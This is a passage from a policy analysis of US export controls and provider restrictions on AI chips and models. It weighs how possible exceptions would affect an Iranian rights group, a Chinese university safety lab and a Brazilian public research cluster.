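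For ordinary translation and writing tools, which are of little use to a front company, the best protection is to require no identity document. A provider has a much stronger case for strict checks on a model that can break into networks. Some activists who do security work will then have to choose between using the best tools and staying anonymous, and none of these methods fully removes that choice.

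### Three users

| Exception | Iranian rights group | Chinese university safety laboratory | Brazilian public research cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size threshold | No help, because sanctions apply at any size | Helps with rented chips if BIS counts each customer separately | Helps most, if the limit counts each member university |
| General licence for named uses | Helps if a supplier will use it | Little help, because companies choose to stay out | Little help, because chips have too many uses |
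| Approved institutions | Dangerous if the list is public | Possible without military ties | Helps, with more paperwork |
| Hosted access | Helps, except in a blackout | Needed to test safeguards | Already available |
| Published research and open weights | Helps with small models | Helps with studying how models work | Helps once it has chips |
| Protection for suppliers | Helps | Little help | Helps local resellers |

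The Iranian group would gain most from a general licence that clearly named AI translation, together with protection for the companies that handle payments and hosting. A free service would be better still, since it needs no bank. The group should also keep a small open-weight model on its own computer to use during a blackout.

The Chinese laboratory's main obstacle is company policy. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) cites legal, regulatory and security risks, and a US licence would not remove all of them. The laboratory could instead send its tests to a trusted institute that already has access. OpenAI gave GPT-5.4-Cyber to the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK's AI Security Institute to evaluate, and either could run a Chinese team's questions and return a summary. This would be slow, and the laboratory would have to reveal its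 methods to a foreign government. The institute would also have to leave out answers that would help an attacker, but the laboratory could still learn whether a safeguard works without having an account.

The Brazilian cluster needs a carefully worded size threshold. If 20 universities pool 64 chips each, the cluster has 1,280 chips and could exceed a limit applied per owner. A limit applied per member university would allow it, and BIS could inspect one building instead of 20.

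Brazil's universities would also find it easier to ask for an exception if they knew what concern they had to address. BIS cites a risk of diversion, but The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026) notes that the agency never explains why it included Brazil. According to the newsletter, the most likely reason is the large TikTok data centre under construction at the port of Pecém. If so, BIS could exempt small university orders without weakening its control on that project.
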